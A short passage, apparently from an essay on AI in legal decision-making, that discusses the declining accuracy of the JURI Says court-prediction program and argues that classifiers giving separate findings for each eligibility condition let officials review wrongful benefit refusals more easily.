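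Collenette and colleagues also cite JURI Says, a program that learned from past judgments to forecast the Court's decisions. Its monthly accuracy fell from 87.2% in January 2021 to 48.9% that November. They attribute its decline over time to changes in the law, but such a large drop in ten months probably also reflects a different mix of cases.

The loss of accuracy on generated cases was modest, but these studies give no comparable figure for real judgments. Whether the loss is acceptable depends partly on how officials use the separate findings. If every condition is required, each refusal rests on at least one "no", and an official can review just those findings. In the five-condition example, she would check an average of 1.1 findings for each eligible claimant wrongly refused, and if she judged them correctly, all of those claimants would be paid. To review a refusal by an ordinary classifier,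 she would have to reconsider the whole claim.
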